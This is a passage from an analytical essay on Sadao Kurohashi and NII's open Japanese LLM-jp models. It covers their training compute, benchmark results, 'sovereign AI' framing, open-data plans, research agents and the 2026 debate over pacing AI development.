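The case for releasing this model is strong. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, was already available to download, so someone planning misuse gained little. Researchers gained a large model with its training data, which was much rarer. In May, the only fully open models on Kurohashi's list for the ministry were English ones of up to 12 billion parameters. The balance would be different for a model that could do serious harm and had no available equivalent, which Kurohashi's general case for openness does not cover.

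### The 172-billion-parameter model and the trillion-parameter plan

After the missed deadline of March 2024, NII promised the larger model for that summer. In the interview, Kurohashi said it would be finished within the year. He mentioned some trouble during training but said the work had gone smoothly since.

Computing time explains part of the delay. NEDO, the agency that helped run the economy ministry's support programme, reports in its summary *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要* that the model was trained on about 400 billion of a planned 1.35 trillion tokens during the programme. The LLMC continued training on rented Japanese servers with education ministry money and eventually reached 2.1 trillion.

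NII released the finished model on 24 December 2024, describing it as the world's largest model with both its parameters and training data made public. The model scored 0.613 on a collection of 26 Japanese datasets, against 0.590 for GPT-3.5, and 0.669 against 0.653 on another Japanese evaluation. The LLMC had kept to its latest schedule and met its target of matching GPT-3.5, but by a narrow margin and about two years after ChatGPT came out.

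Kurohashi already wanted the centre to build a much larger model, with over a trillion parameters, comparable in size to estimates for GPT-4. The project depended on the government approving the budget, and he hoped to complete it in fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. The model didn't appear, and the largest on NII's list of released models in late November 2026 was the one with 172 billion parameters. In April 2026, NII (2026) was planning to release a model with 332 billion parameters by March 2027. It would use only about 31 billion of them for any given token, because its design, a mixture of experts, divides part of the network into sections and activates a few at a time.

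This ambition depended on the budget, so dropping it didn't break a promise. Kurohashi himself had also given a technical reason for doubt. In Karuizawa he explained that an LLM's ability depends on computation, model size and the amount of data. Money can buy the first two, he said, but people have written a limited amount of text, and attempts to train on artificial text weren't going very well. He thought that gains from quantity alone were levelling off and that better data was a more promising direction.

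He was too pessimistic about AI-generated text, at least as a tool for training models. By 2026 the LLM-jp-4 report described using models to select, process or generate training data as common practice. But his emphasis on quality fits the centre's later results. One of its LLM-jp-4 models, with only 8 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on an English conversation test, 7.79 to 7.69. Training a trillion-parameter model would have given the centre experience at that scale, but parameter count was a poor measure of how good its models could become.

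## 2025 and 2026: public acceptance, national capability and AI agents

In spring 2025, the magazine of the company that runs Tokyo's urban expressways published an interview with Kurohashi. Asked first what AI is, he said it was hard to define because machines had only recently begun to show real cleverness, which he distinguished from a supercomputer's speed. He considered understanding language to be the essence of AI because people want AI to interpret complicated contexts flexibly.

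He was referring to LLMs, and the description suits them. It suits AI in general less well, since the software that steers a self-driving car, one of his examples later in the interview, has little need of language. He also said nobody had expected LLMs to become so clever so suddenly.

Kurohashi worried about hallucination and military uses such as AI weapons, but thought it would be wrong to delay AI development to avoid them. He wanted developers to maintain solid technical skills and society to keep looking for suitable ways to use AI, which he saw as an excellent remedy for problems such as labour shortages.

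Kurohashi gave little argument against slowing down beyond these benefits. His position could be defended for faults like hallucination, because further development often fixes faults. He had written that January that newer methods had already dealt with many of the failings critics found in ChatGPT in 2023, though not hallucination. This reasoning doesn't apply to weapons, which better AI may make more dangerous. It is also hard to reconcile with his warning, repeated in this interview, that an AI beyond human control might suddenly emerge from closed research, because extra time to prepare would be valuable if that danger is real.

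### The security-camera analogy

Kurohashi repeated his point from Karuizawa that the use of AI would depend largely on whether society accepted it. He said people had begun to accept self-driving cars because the cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. In education, he said, AI could already teach subjects such as mathematics and English as well as a teacher, but its use remained limited, perhaps because of psychological resistance. He expected more resistance in medicine. He said AI makes mistakes, but the probability is quite low, and the important thing is to decide how much to leave to it through law or similar rules.

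Kurohashi compared this to security cameras, which many people at first opposed as a threat to privacy. People later came to see them as normal because they helped greatly to deter crime. He stressed that people's attitudes had changed, not the cameras' accuracy.

This plausibly describes how people get used to a technology, but it doesn't show that they were right to. The original objection was about privacy, which a fall in crime doesn't address. People may have decided that the benefit was worth the loss of privacy, or they may have stopped noticing the cameras. The technology can also change after people accept it. Cameras connected to face-recognition software can track a named person around a city, which someone who agreed to a camera outside a shop may never have considered. AI changes faster than cameras did, so people could easily accept a chatbot that answers questions and soon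 find that it also sends emails and spends money.

The low probability of mistakes he cites also needs a closer look. A thousand doctors who each make occasional mistakes will mostly make different ones, but if they all rely on the same model, a single fault can affect patients in every hospital. Some resistance to AI also has good reasons. Kurohashi himself argued in 2023 that schools should restrict ChatGPT in the early stages of learning, and a pupil can fail to learn even from an accurate answer.

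His call for legal limits is the stronger part of the argument, because a law can require evidence before the public gets used to a product. For cars, the evidence could be accident rates on comparable roads, and for medical AI, results on the same kinds of patients that doctors treat. He didn't propose a particular test or limit in the interview, but said the scope for using AI should depend on the level of danger. In the January article he had asked for careful discussion, experiments and design before society accepts AI agents, which make decisions and act on their own. Running the experiments first would avoid the main weakness of the camera story.

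### Had growth levelled off?

Immediately after rejecting a slowdown, Kurohashi said, as he had in Karuizawa, that growth in quantities such as the number of parameters and the size of the corpus seemed to be levelling off somewhat. He had written in January, though, that AI's progress showed no sign of stopping, and had credited several other sources of improvement. Models could look up documents before answering, write programs to solve a problem, or work through a longer process of trial and error, as OpenAI's o1 did. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and still matched GPT-4 on benchmarks. He put GPT-4 at around 2 trillion parameters, which was a guess because OpenAI had never published the figure.

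Later evidence mostly supports him. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model's performance two years later with one thirty-sixth of the computation.

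NII's own models offer another test. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

172-billion-parameter model (2024): 6 × 172 billion × 2.1 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

LLM-jp-4 8B (2026): 6 × 8.6 billion × 11.7 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^23

The newer model took a little over a quarter as much computation as the older one. The older model narrowly beat GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests, while the newer one beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, on a Japanese conversation test. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Kurohashi was right about parameters. He was less right about data, because NII trained the newer, smaller model on more than five times as much text.

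Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need computers to find better algorithms. A small national project can copy methods others publish, but will find it harder to discover as many of its own.

### Open data, news articles and handguns

The January article gives Kurohashi's fullest account of how open science and generative AI could help each other. Researchers publish their papers and data, developers use them to improve AI, and researchers then use the AI to produce new knowledge and data. He pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when shared data helped researchers understand the virus and develop vaccines quickly. Japan was about to require researchers with competitive public grants to put their peer-reviewed papers and supporting data in open repositories immediately after publication.

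The cycle can also spread mistakes. If researchers publish false AI output and developers then train on it, the next model may repeat the error, which a published paper would now appear to support. People still have to check for such errors, though open data makes them easier to find.

Kurohashi wanted the cycle to include more than academic work. He recalled a 2008 proposal by Makoto Nagao, then head of the National Diet Library, to lend digitised books for about the cost of travelling to the nearest library and pass the money to publishers and authors. More than 15 years later, nobody had put it into practice. By November 2025, Kurohashi was arranging access to text from 300,000 government publications held by the library. The text comes to 13.7 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of the training text for LLM-jp-4, so its value would have to come from how it differs from web text.

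The article also clarifies his proposal to train on a third to a half of each work that needs more care. Many news and magazine sites show about that much of an article for free and charge for the rest, and he thought developers should be able to train on the free part. This limit may protect long magazine features, but a news report usually gives the main facts first, so the free part may be all an AI service needs to replace the report.

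Kurohashi had changed his view of misuse since 2023, when he compared AI to a knife. He now wrote that generative AI could be said to be at the level of a handgun. People can buy a kitchen knife without a permit, he wrote, but a society where they could buy a handgun that way would be an uneasy one. He mentioned hacking programs and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The handgun comparison is hard to reconcile with publishing models for anyone to download. A few paragraphs later he blamed closed development for many of the public's anxieties about AI, and he didn't discuss how this fits with the comparison.

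### What "sovereign" means

On 25 November 2025, Kurohashi gave a talk in English titled "Building a Sovereign LLM Ecosystem through Open and Team Science". The word "sovereign" doesn't appear again in the slides. He comes closest to defining it in his report to an education ministry committee on 30 July 2026, *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*. There he says the aim is a foundation that lets Japan research, develop and use AI on its own initiative and in a way it can trust.

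This aim is broader than the open model with good Japanese text that Kurohashi called for in March 2023, and includes trained people, computers, safety research, and models for hospitals and schools. It also assumes that other countries will want the same. In slides for a ministry working group on 24 April 2026, Kurohashi wrote that no country could develop sovereign AI alone. NII has signed research agreements with institutes in China, South Korea and Brazil. In July 2026 it added two Indian partners, and the prime ministers of Japan and India announced this in a joint statement.

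The new framing fits the best argument from 2023, that Japan needs the ability to build a model. It also fits NII's practice, which depends heavily on foreign work. LLM-jp-4 8B uses the network design of Meta's Llama 2, and the larger LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B uses one from Alibaba's Qwen3. NII trained both on American-designed chips and used an American model, GPT-5.4, to grade their answers. Most of the training text is in English. According to NII's *約12兆トークンの良質なコーパスで学習した新たな国産LLM「LLM-jp-4 8Bモデル」「LLM-jp-4 32B-A3Bモデル」をオープンソースライセンスで公開* (2026), about 700 billion of the corpus's 19.5 trillion tokens are Japanese, or under 4 per cent, although NII adjusted how heavily the training used each part. Kurohashi had complained in November that Japanese made up only 1.4 per cent of the most widely used web corpus.

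These dependencies matter to different degrees. Meta can't take back a published network design, and Japan could still use English text if relations with the United States got worse. Chips are a bigger problem, because Japan would need a steady supply to keep up.

In April, Kurohashi gave another reason not to rely on others. He thought it was unclear whether companies would keep releasing open models, because Meta's Llama had lost momentum and leading members of the Qwen team had left in March. The concern is reasonable, but companies were still releasing them. His slides list Google's release of Gemma 4 that month under a permissive licence. He also described OLMo, the fully open American project, as limited to English, but left out Apertus, a fully open multilingual model from two Swiss universities that he had listed in November. Japan therefore had more alternatives than he suggested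 in April.

A sovereign model could also end up repeating the government's position, but at least one published example avoids this. In July 2026, NII added 300 regionally sensitive questions to AnswerCarefully, its safety dataset. One question is whether Takeshima, a group of islets held by South Korea, belongs to Japan, and the dataset's reference answer explains both governments' claims.

### LLM-jp-4

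NII released the first two LLM-jp-4 models on 3 April 2026. One has 8.6 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion but uses only 3.8 billion at a time. A third model, which uses all of its 33 billion parameters, followed later in the year. By late November, LLM-jp's release list included updated versions of all three, called LLM-jp-4.1.

Training used about 11.7 trillion tokens in two main stages. The first 10.5 trillion came from web pages, government and parliamentary documents, program code and other sources. The second stage, of about 1.2 trillion tokens, added text written by AI models, including examples of instructions and answers. Kurohashi reports in a summary for the operators of the computing system that NII then turned the first two models into assistants using about 1.3 million instructions with answers and 150,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers.

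NII's main claim is about Japanese MT-Bench, a test of conversations with more than one turn, which GPT-5.4 marks out of 10. LLM-jp gives these scores in its description of the 33-billion-parameter model, along with results on safety questions from AnswerCarefully and on a set of human-written instructions:

| Model | Japanese MT-Bench | AnswerCarefully | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 8.98 | 4.41 | 4.83 |
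| LLM-jp-4 33B | 8.00 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 | 3.70 | 3.61 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.33 | 3.55 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 7.29 | 4.00 | 4.07 |

All three Japanese models beat GPT-4o on the conversation test, and the first two also beat Qwen3-8B, which scored 7.14. This is a good result for models of their size. But GPT-4o scores higher on both of the other tests, which LLM-jp designed, so NII's claim to have surpassed it holds only for some benchmarks, a limit stated in the subtitle of the April announcement. GPT-5.4 also marked its own answers and may favour its own style, so its lead is less certain. LLM-jp warns that the models are at an early stage and that it hasn't tuned them to ensure safety.

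Kurohashi's July report includes a multiple-choice test on Japanese culture. One question asks about manners at a hot spring, where the right answer is to keep hair and towels out of the water. LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B got 55 per cent right and the 8B model 47 per cent, against 34 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 21 per cent for Qwen3-8B. These results support the case for training on Japanese material, but formatting errors may have lowered some of the scores. An earlier LLM-jp model got only 0.5 per cent, when guessing among four choices would give 25 per cent, probably because it failed to answer in the required format. The report doesn't give scores for the leading closed models, so it doesn't show whether they would do worse on questions about Japan.

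The gap to the leading models of late 2026 is much wider than one point on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4 dates from March, and by November OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra, whose main rivals were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. The difficult benchmarks in Kurohashi's July report include a science question about which of four energy gaps would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states with known lifetimes, which can be answered with one application of the uncertainty principle. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day, and the model got 49 right.

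In November 2025, Kurohashi planned a larger NII model with 235 billion parameters. In April 2026, NII announced a model with 332 billion. By July, training had begun on that model, with its size reduced to 305 billion, and Kurohashi expected it to finish around March 2027. The model may narrow the gap to last year's leading models, but there is little reason to expect it to catch up with the current ones.

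LLM-jp-4 can be useful without leading the field. The company Third-intelligence has already built an experimental model, *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1*, by giving LLM-jp-4 further training in reasoning. The published training data also makes LLM-jp-4 useful for research, although LLM-jp had to leave out some licensed text.

### Agents and AI for science

Kurohashi opened his April 2026 slides with a list of discoveries made with AI, including solutions to long-unsolved problems in mathematics and findings in archaeology and medicine. Three years earlier, he had doubted that a language model could have creative insights like Einstein's.

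In the same slides he presented NII Deep Research, an agent that searches for papers or researchers. A user might ask which disaster researchers already work with computer scientists. The agent writes three search queries, sends them to CiNii, a Japanese academic database, and summarises the results. It then looks for angles it has missed and searches again with new queries, repeating this until it reaches a set limit. It discards weak results, groups the rest by topic and writes a report with references. Users can check the findings against these references, but can't tell from them whether every query missed a relevant paper.

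Kurohashi wants NII to offer open models to all of Japanese academia, including the humanities. He argued that it would be unhealthy for researchers to depend entirely on closed services, because these are expensive for institutions, make experiments hard to reproduce and are unsuitable for confidential data. He estimated that about 1.43 million researchers and students would need around 400 computing nodes, which would cost about 10.5 billion yen a year to own and run or 14 billion yen to rent.

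Owning the machines costs roughly 7,300 yen per user per year, which is cheap, but he based this estimate on the 8-billion-parameter model. Many researchers would probably still pay for a stronger closed service for difficult work, so the shared system would save less than it appears to. It may be best suited to confidential data and experiments that others need to repeat exactly.

His July report extends the plans to education and the review of research grants. In grant review, agents would suggest reviewers, check applications for inconsistencies, find related papers and summarise reviewers' comments, and people would make the decisions. This follows his advice to decide in advance what to leave to AI. But keeping the decision with people is only a partial safeguard, because a reviewer with many applications may rely on the agent's list of problems, and applicants may learn to write applications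 to suit the agent.

Kurohashi was due to give a two-hour lecture on generative AI and social change at a national computing conference on 2 September 2026. In the abstract, he says he will discuss the obstacles to transparent and reliable AI but doesn't specify them. No report of the talk has surfaced.

By then, slowing AI development had become a mainstream proposal. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A limited search of the 2026 press found no comment from Kurohashi on these calls or on Japan's AI policy, so this account of his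 policy views that year relies on his presentations to ministry committees. His spring 2025 remark is a poor guide to what he would think of Amodei's proposal, because he was rejecting delay as an answer to hallucination and weapons, and the wait Amodei proposes would probably not affect a model the size of LLM-jp-4.
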